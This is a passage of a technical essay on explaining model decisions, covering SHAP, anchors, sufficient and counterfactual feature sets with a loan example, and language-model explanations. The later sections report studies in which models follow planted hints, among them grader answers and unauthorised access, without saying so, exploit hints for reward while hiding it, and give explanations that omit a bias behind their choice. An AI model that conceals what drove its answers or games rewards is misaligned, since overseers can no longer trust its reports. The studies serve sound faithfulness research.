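SHAP's defenders can reply that it is meant to explain how an applicant's features account for the gap between the model's output for that applicant and the average output, not to identify what would change the decision. For that purpose, its result in the two-feature example is reasonable, because learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output for someone who doesn't yet know $x_1$.

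In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider a version of this defence in which the two kinds of importance can't be compared. They answer that nobody needs to change an irrelevant feature to get a different prediction, so giving it importance misleads people. SHAP is therefore a poor guide to what keeps or changes a prediction, though some users may not want such a guide.

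Developers, by contrast, often want to know whether the training data are flawed. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this can tell that the data are flawed without knowing which words would have flipped that one prediction.

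The defence fails when people use attributions to answer counterfactual questions, which they were not designed for. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measured result. A value of zero cannot establish what would happen without the criteria.

SHAP serves one purpose of the letters sent to rejected loan applicants but can fail at another. When a lender adds up points, SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, which is one of the comparisons the American guidance suggests. In the loan example, a list with low income at the top fairly describes what counted against the applicant. But Cheon and colleagues point out that these letters are also supposed to help people get credit later. If the applicant took the first reason as advice and found a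 better-paid job, they would still have 6 points, and the lender would refuse them again.

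## Rules and similar cases as explanations

A lender can also explain a refusal by stating conditions that were enough for it, instead of ranking features or suggesting changes. For example, it could say, "We refuse everyone who has both a low income and a high card balance, and you have both." The applicant can then see exactly which other cases this rule covers. But someone still has to choose the rule's features, so both objections to counterfactuals can apply to rules too.

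### Anchors

The best-known rules of this kind are anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is a short list of conditions that the case meets, chosen so that the model almost always gives the same output to other cases that meet them. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a model rated as positive, the anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad".

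"Almost always" has a precise meaning. If $x$ is the case to explain and $A$ is the rule, the rule's precision has to reach a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\bigr)\ge\tau$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $D(\cdot\mid A)$ is a distribution of altered cases that meet the rule. For tabular data, the method fixes the features in the rule and fills in the rest from real records. A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that meet it. The search works as follows:

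1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone.
2. Extend it by each possible condition in turn, and estimate the precision of each new rule by running the model on sample cases. To save runs, keep sampling only the leading rules and their closest rivals until it is clear which are better.
3. Keep the ten most precise rules and extend them in the next round.
4. Of the rules that pass the threshold with high confidence, return the one with the greatest coverage.

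In the loan example, suppose all 16 possible applications are equally common. The lender refuses 7 in 8 applicants with a low income, 6 in 8 with a short credit history, 6 in 8 with a high card balance, and 5 in 8 with the postcode. No single mark reaches a precision of 0.95, but four pairs of marks have a precision of 1, including low income with the postcode. Each pair covers a quarter of applicants, so the search has no basis for choosing among them.

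If 70% of applicants instead have the postcode mark, while half still have each of the others, "low income and this postcode" covers 35% of applicants and the other three pairs cover 25% each, so the search returns the rule with the postcode. The feature with the fewest points gets into the explanation because many applicants live in the area. The explanation also depends on software settings. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default code for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, which can take a lot of computation to find.

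Anchors do make it clear when they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output for new cases. The students could answer "I don't know". The table shows how they did after seeing one explanation.

| | No explanation | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income data: predictions attempted | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Income data: correct when attempted | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% |
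| Reoffending data: predictions attempted | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Reoffending data: correct when attempted | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |

Students with an anchor attempted far fewer predictions but got nearly all of them right. On the income data, they also took less than half as long per prediction as students with a LIME explanation. But after a second explanation, the LIME group was slightly more accurate on the income data (89.9% against 87.4%), though much less accurate on the reoffending data. The study didn't measure which features the students thought were most important, so it can't show whether anchors avoid that misreading.

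### Sets that guarantee the decision

An anchor allows exceptions, but a sufficient set does not. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if the applicant's values for those features guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take:

$$C(x_S;z_{\bar S})=C(x)\quad\text{for every } z$$

The altered case takes the features in $S$ from the real application $x$ and the rest from $z$, which can be any application. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Researchers call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations or sufficient reasons. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relates them to "even if" explanations, and a lender could phrase one that way: "With your income and card balance, we would have refused you even if you had a long credit history and lived elsewhere."

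*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example of the difference. A model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was that the animal, as recorded in the dataset, had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. A rule without exceptions needed six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

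When anchors were checked against every possible input, more than 99% had an exception on two of the five datasets, and more than 80% on two others. Anchors are not meant to pass a test this strict, since a single exception is enough to fail it, even an input that would never occur in practice. But the results do show that an anchor is not a guarantee.

In the loan example, a set of marks is sufficient if it adds up to at least 5 points by itself, and no single mark is worth that much.

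| Marks in the set | Points | Enough for a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Income, credit history | 7 | Yes |
| Income, card balance | 6 | Yes |
| Income, postcode | 5 | Yes |
| Credit history, card balance | 5 | Yes |
| Credit history, postcode | 4 | No |
| Card balance, postcode | 3 | No |

Any three marks include at least one pair that is sufficient for the denial, so no set of three is minimal. The denial therefore has four minimal sufficient sets, each of which leaves out two marks that also counted against the applicant.

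The third set also gives a false impression of how much each factor weighs. "Your income and postcode were enough for a refusal" is true, but it lists postcode, worth 1 point, beside income, worth 4, and omits credit history, worth 3. Postcode is in the set only because income alone falls one point short of a refusal.

Sufficient sets do better here in one respect. The shortest counterfactual explanations never include the postcode, but the shortest rule may. All four minimal sufficient sets have two features, so which one is given as the shortest rule depends on the search.

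The standard search starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. It drops a feature for good if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. In the loan example, the result depends on the order in which the search tries the marks:

- **Largest first:** Without income, the other marks still add up to 6, so income goes. Credit history and card balance have to stay, and the postcode can go. The explanation is credit history and card balance.
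- **Smallest first:** The postcode and card balance go, and the explanation is income and credit history.
- **Credit history and card balance first:** Both go, and the explanation is income and postcode.

So a search that begins with the heaviest mark produces an explanation without it.

### How sufficient and counterfactual sets are related

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that each minimal counterfactual set is a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one feature from every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its features would leave at least one of those sets unrepresented.

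The applicant is still refused as long as one sufficient set remains intact, so reversing the decision requires changing at least one feature in every sufficient set. Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one member of every counterfactual set, keeping those features unchanged blocks every way of reversing the decision, so those features guarantee the refusal. The original proof draws on Raymond Reiter's 1987 result about diagnosing faults.

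The table checks the theorem on the loan example. Each cell gives the marks that a counterfactual set shares with a sufficient set.

| Counterfactual set | Income, history | Income, balance | Income, postcode | History, balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, history | Both | Income | Income | History |
| Income, balance | Income | Both | Income | Balance |
| History, balance, postcode | History | Balance | Postcode | Both |

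No cell is empty, so every counterfactual set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set. Each counterfactual set also needs all its features. For example, without the postcode, the last counterfactual set would share none with "income and postcode". There are no other minimal hitting sets, because a set with income needs only credit history or card balance to cover the last column, while a set without income needs all three other features.

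The full collections of minimal sufficient sets and minimal counterfactual sets therefore mention exactly the same features. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states this as a separate result. In the loan example, both collections mention all four marks. The omission objection therefore applies to showing only one explanation out of several, and a lender that switched from counterfactuals to rules would still face it.

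The theorem also explains why anchors can be very long. If changing one feature alone would reverse a decision, every sufficient set must include that feature. A borderline case often has many such features, so it has long rules even though its counterfactuals are short. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model classified as high-income with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change would have reversed the prediction, and the anchor listed nine of his twelve features.

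The match between the collections depends on both methods allowing the same changes. For example, if the reference value of income is itself low, income disappears from the counterfactual sets but stays in the sufficient sets, which have to hold for every possible income.

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, derive both collections from a single formula, which they call the complete reason for a decision. In the loan example, the complete reason is either a low income with any other mark, or a short credit history with a high card balance. This is short enough to include in a letter, and an applicant could work out every sufficient and counterfactual set from it. For a larger model, the formula may be too long to read.

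### The cost of finding them

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal sufficient set and every minimal counterfactual set of features for models that combine many small decision trees. On the German credit data, each person had an average of 59.2 sufficient sets and 66.8 counterfactual sets, and finding them took about 17 seconds. On Lending Club data, the averages were only 1.8 and 2.0. There were usually fewer sufficient sets than counterfactual sets, but they tended to contain more features.

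Other models have far more sufficient sets. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021), one decision tree had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient sets for a single image of a handwritten digit, some with very different pixels. Audemard and colleagues conclude that one such set is not informative enough, and suggest reporting which features appear in every set, which appear in at least one, and how often each appears. In the loan example, income appears in three of the four sufficient sets, credit history and card balance in two each, and postcode in one. These counts rank the marks in the same order as their power over the decision, whereas the counts over counterfactual sets ranked income equally with credit history and card balance.

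For some models, finding even one smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the size of the problem grows.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest counterfactual set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with yes-or-no features | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | Easy |
| Neural network | Harder still | NP-hard |

For a linear model, the smallest sufficient set can be found by adding the most important features until they guarantee the decision, as *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows. In the loan example, this gives income and credit history. For neural networks, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is computationally hard. In practice, it is often quicker to find the counterfactual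 sets first and compute the smallest sufficient set from them than to search for it directly, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023).

Finding an irreducible set is easier than finding the smallest one, but sufficient sets still take more computation to find than counterfactual sets. With known methods, the number of solver checks grows in proportion to the number of features for sufficient sets, and only with the logarithm of that number for counterfactual sets.

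Allowing exceptions, as anchors do, makes rules shorter, but adding a true condition can then lower a rule's precision. Suppose another applicant has every mark except the postcode. "Low income" has a precision of 7/8, but "low income and a good postcode" has a precision of only 3/4, because the good postcode removes one way of reaching 5 points. A search therefore can't stop when removing any single condition would make the rule too imprecise, because removing several at once might not. Bassan and colleagues report that finding an irreducible rule of this kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

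### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

A rule can also come with a measure of how much it leaves out. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define two probabilities for a condition $c$ and an outcome $y$:

$$PS(c,y)=P\bigl(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1\bigr)$$

$$PN(c,y)=P\bigl(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y\bigr)$$

The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is how often the outcome occurs when the condition holds, which equals an anchor's precision. The probability of necessity, $PN$, is how often the condition holds when the outcome occurs. Both can also apply to a list of rules, where the condition is that at least one rule holds. In the loan example, the lender refuses nine of the 16 equally common applications.

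| Rules shown | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7/8 | 7/9 |
| Any one of the four sufficient pairs | 1 | 4/9 |
| Income with credit history, income with card balance | 1 | 6/9 |
| All four pairs | 1 | 1 |

A lender that shows one pair could add that it accounts for fewer than half of all refusals, which would warn the applicant that applications are also refused for other reasons. But the figure doesn't identify those reasons or show whether they apply to this applicant. It also doesn't correct the impression that the postcode is important, since all four pairs have the same values. And necessity here differs from necessity in the but-for test, where it means that the outcome would have been different without the condition.

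Their algorithm, LENS, goes through the candidate sets from smaller to larger, keeps each one that reaches the required sufficiency, and skips any that contains a set it has already kept. It then reports the necessity of the whole list. Watson and colleagues tested it against three other methods:

- **SHAP:** For 50 cases of German credit data and 25 emails, they compared the features SHAP ranked highest with the LENS set of the same size. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size from one to nine features.
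- **Anchors:** For 100 cases of German credit data with a threshold of 0.9, the anchor fell short in 14% of cases and LENS never did.
- **DiCE:** For 50 people in census data, LENS found less costly changes in the vast majority of cases.

LENS searches directly for high sufficiency, so its advantage over SHAP is unsurprising. The anchor settings also allowed a 10% failure rate, not far below the 14% observed. The clearer benefit is that LENS returns a list instead of a single rule. However, it has to consider every combination of features, so it works only with a modest number of them. For the emails, Watson and colleagues grouped the text into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

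*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) instead looks for one set that is both sufficient and necessary, using another definition of necessity. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest vary at random, and let $f_\emptyset$ be the average when all of them vary. If $\bar S$ is the rest of the features, the method looks for a small set that minimises

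$$\alpha\,\bigl|f(x)-f_S(x)\bigr|+(1-\alpha)\,\bigl|f_{\bar S}(x)-f_\emptyset\bigr|$$

The first gap is small if the set alone reproduces the output. The second is small if the output without the set is the same as the output for an unknown case. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two gaps.

This does separate the four pairs in the loan example. All four guarantee the denial, so the first gap is always 0. The average refusal rate is 9/16.

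| Pair | Refusal rate when the pair varies | Second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income, credit history | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Income, card balance | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Income, postcode | 1 | 7/16 |
| Credit history, card balance | 1 | 7/16 |

Income and postcode do badly as a pair because credit history and card balance guarantee a denial even when those two vary. The method prefers the two pairs that are both sufficient sets and counterfactual sets, so it avoids making the postcode look important. But an explanation limited to two features still leaves two out.

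The same paper tested the approach on a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient set included one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, it included only the left side. The necessary set included at least part of every haemorrhage, because any that remained visible could still lead the model to detect bleeding. The omission objection applies here because one haemorrhage is enough for the prediction, so a rule can leave out the others.

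For a model that detects smiles, the sufficient set marked only the mouth, while the necessary set added features such as dimples and eyes. On Californian income data, the selected features changed as $\alpha$ moved from necessity towards sufficiency, so someone still has to decide which kind of importance to report. The findings about which parts of the scans were missing come from looking at a few examples, so they don't show how often parts are missing.

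### Similar past cases

A lender could instead show the applicant similar cases and their outcomes, such as the closest past applicants or prototypes, which are cases chosen to represent a larger group. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey, notes that people already tend to compare predictions for different cases. When the similar case has a different outcome, the comparison amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

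A complete record of a similar past case includes every feature that the model uses, without singling any out. But readers have to work out for themselves which similarities and differences mattered, and they may get it wrong.

Suppose the lender has records of all 16 possible applications and measures similarity by the number of marks two people share. The four people closest to the applicant each have one mark fewer, and the lender refused all of them. The applicant can correctly conclude that clearing any one mark would not have been enough. But someone who sees only the person from a different postcode might conclude that the lender ignores postcodes. Together, the four cases also make all the marks seem equally unimportant, since removing any one of them doesn't change the decision.

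Accepted applicants are more informative, but the lender has to choose which ones to show. One of the two closest differs from the applicant in the marks for income and credit history, and the other in the marks for income and card balance. If the lender shows only one, it leaves out the same alternatives as the corresponding counterfactual. A different measure of similarity could select someone else.

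Real people also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the decision. If a similar person who was accepted is 20 years older and has a different job, the applicant can't tell from the record whether the model uses age or occupation. Unlike a minimal counterfactual set, a past case includes differences that weren't needed to reverse the decision, so it can suggest discrimination where there is none or hide real discrimination among harmless differences.

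A similar case from the training data may show whether someone repaid a loan, but not whether the current model would grant them one. An applicant who is told that they resemble several people who defaulted learns something about the data, but the model may not have relied on that resemblance. To explain the decision, the lender would have to run the same model on the past cases and report its decisions on them.

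## Explanations of and by language models

A language model takes in text instead of a fixed list of features, but researchers can still change its input and see whether the output changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named a and b instead, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names were a but-for cause of the mistake.

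One can list every minimal counterfactual set for the loan example, but not for a text, because a text can be edited in endless ways. Researchers also look for explanations inside the network and in what the model writes about its own answers.

### Switching off parts of the network

A language model has many layers, each with components such as neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Ablation switches off a component, or replaces its output with an average, to see how the model's answer changes. Activation patching replaces the output with the one the component produces on a different text. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The manager", which the model should continue with "is":

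1. Run the model on "The managers" and save one component's output.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how strongly it prefers "is" to "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but insert the saved output.
4. Measure how far the preference has moved towards "are".

This is a counterfactual test of a single output, and the inserted value serves as the reference value. That value can be as unrealistic as some of the altered loan applications. For instance, if the outputs of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, a combination that never occurs in the model.

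Mueller argues that these tests miss causes when several components could each produce the effect alone. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to drive a third close to its maximum. Switching off one of them changes almost nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The same thing happens with the marks in the overdetermined loan denial.

Measuring a score instead of a decision helps if the effects are additive. For example, clearing any mark lowers the applicant's total, even though the lender refuses the loan. Mueller accepts that effects in neural networks are often additive, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But the effects of the two neurons aren't additive, because the third neuron's output levels off. Researchers also tend to keep only the components whose effect exceeds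 some threshold, which turns the graded measure back into a yes or no.

### Backup components

The confirmed cases involve preemption. Early work on GPT-2 Small found "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when a researcher ablates the head that normally does it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reported that when a whole attention layer was ablated, another had a larger effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation occurs across model sizes and families, but is imperfect. These old results on small models don't show how common backups are in current ones.

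Ablation therefore underestimates the importance of the head that normally performs the task, because the backup head compensates for part of the loss. It also does not detect the backup head's role unless the first head is already ablated. Both objections to counterfactual explanations apply to tests of single components.

The backup is like Billy's rock, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not. An explanation can leave out the backup if the reader only wants to know what produced this answer, but not if the reader wants to change the answer.

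To find backups, Mueller suggests ablating the components already found and searching again. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because there is no first component to start from. Testing every combination would take too long, so Mueller proposes a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Mueller also suggests using more varied texts, which can help distinguish components that look interchangeable. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may both promote the names of countries, and look the same until a text contains only one kind of term.

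Another remedy is to test a component by removing it where it is active and inserting it where it is inactive. The table shows both tests applied to three simple systems.

| The system acts if | Removing one part when all are present | Adding one part when none are present |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two parts is present | No change | It acts |
| Both of two parts are present | It stops acting | No change |
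| The loan marks add up to at least 5 | No change | No change |

Adding a part reveals causes that are each enough alone. It doesn't help with the loan denial, because no single mark is enough for a refusal. The researcher still has to test marks in combination.

Tests that measure only the final output can also miss the earlier steps of a computation. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a very small model, had found a component that continues numbered lists, but not what that component depends on. Mueller measured effects on the component instead of on the model's answer, and found detectors for particular numbers, which feed detectors for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences.

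Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that describe a language model's internal activity, in words or as lists of features, without intervening on it. They gave the tools to a second language model, which had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool explicitly described the edited part as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

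### Counterfactuals that a model gives for its own answers

An easier method is to ask the language model what would have changed its answer. A model that predicts a high risk of heart disease might reply that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. But the model may not have tested this, so the reply can be false.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested the counterfactual explanations that seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave for their own predictions. The three simple tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could ask a model for a prediction on every case and find the nearest one with a different prediction. They then asked the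 model for a counterfactual and, in a new conversation, had it make a prediction for that case.

A counterfactual is valid if the prediction changes. For valid ones, they also measured the excess distance

$$d(x,x')-d(x,x_M)$$

where $x$ is the original case, $x'$ is the model's counterfactual and $x_M$ is the nearest case with a different prediction. A distance of 1 spans the whole dataset. The table gives the results for o3.

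| Request | Valid | Excess distance: income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual | 100% | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| The smallest counterfactual | About 40% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The other models showed the same trade-off. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36% when the models were asked for the smallest change. Even then, they found a nearest counterfactual in only 15% of cases across the three tasks.

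When they weren't asked for the smallest change, the models often changed far more than they needed to. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. This is like telling the loan applicant to clear all four marks. The advice is true and omits nothing, but it wrongly suggests that every change was necessary. Asking for the smallest change could produce the opposite error, such as advice to clear only the card balance, which would lead to another refusal. That advice is false, whereas the two objections to counterfactual explanations assume that the explanation is at least true.

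Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable predictions as the cause of the failures, since 91% of one model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task. Poor arithmetic could not explain all the failures either, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases in a separate test. But in 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case. Explicitly telling it to do so raised the share of its house-price counterfactuals that were valid only from 21% to 23%.

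Counterfactuals are also unreliable for free text. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. They asked each model to revise school maths problems so that the answer would become a given number. With the basic prompt, the revisions produced that number in at most 13% of cases. Results on other tasks were usually much better but varied widely between models.

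They also found that the check is meaningful only in a new conversation. One model's validity on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86% when the model could still see the earlier request, which included the target number. An applicant who asked a chatbot to confirm its own advice in the same conversation could therefore get false reassurance.

### Results on later models

Larger models are better at writing counterfactual explanations of their own answers about free text, at least within two older families. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. With each doubling in model size, the edits changed the model's answer 12 percentage points more often. When a model first had to identify the evidence for its answer, its edits were smaller and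 closer to the words that people considered important, but changed the answer less often. An explanation can therefore look better to people while describing the model less accurately. The study measured how close the edited texts were to the originals, but not whether the edits were the smallest possible, because nobody can search all texts for the smallest edit.

For newer models, the evidence concerns explanations in ordinary prose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models tried to predict each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. If $a_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

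$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

If an explanation raises the predicting models' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it has removed 30% of their errors. The explanations actually removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, so they contained information about how the models decide. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

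In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. Its explanation left out the pedestrians' sex, which was a but-for cause of the choice.

Such cases don't show that models generally hide bias. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the similar case differed in education, but no more common when it differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they use the most relevant features. The researchers didn't ask for the smallest change in this study, so it doesn't show whether newer models would pass the 2025 test.

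Researchers disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. In the 2026 study, a model's own explanations were more useful for prediction than those of other models that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict the results of activation patching and found that Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting its own. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of prompt edits, each learned to predict the other's behaviour just as well as its own.

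Training improved these predictions considerably, including for kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can try the edit. A lender could do this before sending an explanation, instead of relying on the model's self-knowledge.

### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether the chain of thought includes what influenced the answer by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. They keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

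The best-known study of this kind is Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and information from unauthorised access. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

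Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. This rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and also depended on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
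| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests this may be because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judging was more lenient. A second method of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 83% instead of 70%, so these percentages depend on how the cases are judged as well as on the model.

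A person who sees only the final answer learns less. In a rough keyword count, about 87% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked for exactly one option, so many final answers may have been too short to mention reasons.

The newest study tests models in conditions closer to how people use AI agents, which read emails and files as they work. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's views, such as their politics. They placed it either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the results of an email search, and presented it either as a plain summary or as raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

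When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. Such statements were less common for all 15 models when the information came from a tool result rather than a user message, and also when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

Models sometimes followed a preference without saying so, and how often they did this differed between preferences in the user's message and those from tools. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because more answers silently followed preferences in the user's message, so the narrowing doesn't mainly reflect better disclosure.

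This test gives weaker evidence of influence than a planted hint does. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the information, but an answer could still match the preference by chance. They also required the reasoning to state a decision, whereas the hint studies required only an acknowledgement, so the rates are not comparable.

### Whether silence means the reasoning is false

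Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete instead of false. No short text can describe everything that happens in a large network. They tested whether reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried its influence. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the reasoning written without it, and $c_h$ the reasoning written with it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect of the hint is the average of

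$$p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

The question is the same in both terms, so any difference must come from the reasoning. For the professor hint, the effect was clearly above zero in all three small models tested. The hint changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

They also had the models write their reasoning repeatedly. Across 16 versions, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Repetition barely increased mentions of hints in metadata or in marks beside an option, so brevity is a poor explanation for those omissions.

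Only 36% of the mentions their automated judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their other results held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. But even if the reasoning influenced the answer, a reader who isn't told about the professor's opinion can't discount it.

### How the omission differs from that in a loan explanation

By definition, a counterfactual search leaves out features such as the postcode, so anyone who knows the definition can expect the omission. Continuing the search would bring the postcode back.

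No such rule determines what a language model leaves out of an explanation. It may omit things because it is compressing, or because of how it was trained. Mayne and colleagues note that standard training methods never reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation. Training can also reward a model for using a hint but not for disclosing it. According to Young, models that learned to exploit hints for reward in experiments by Chen and colleagues mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

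Also, unlike the postcode, which was not a but-for cause of the denial, a hint that changed the answer is a but-for cause of that answer. A search for minimal counterfactual sets could find the hint immediately, because removing it alone changes the answer back. The closer parallel is the bank that told a woman about her salary but not her gender, when changing either would have changed the decision.

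But the hint tests miss the same cases as the but-for test. Suppose a model would have chosen option B anyway, and the prompt also contains a hint that would have been enough by itself to make it choose B. Removing the hint doesn't change the answer, so the test treats the hint as having no influence and doesn't check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

A lender can remedy an incomplete explanation by reporting more minimal sets, each of which is true of the model, but asking a language model for a longer explanation may add reasons that had no effect on its answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its method achieves full disclosure on the hint test, but only if the model's answers don't vary between runs and a second model correctly identifies whether an explanation credits the hint. The second condition is hard to meet, given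 that Zaman and Srivastava's judge performed poorly at a similar task.
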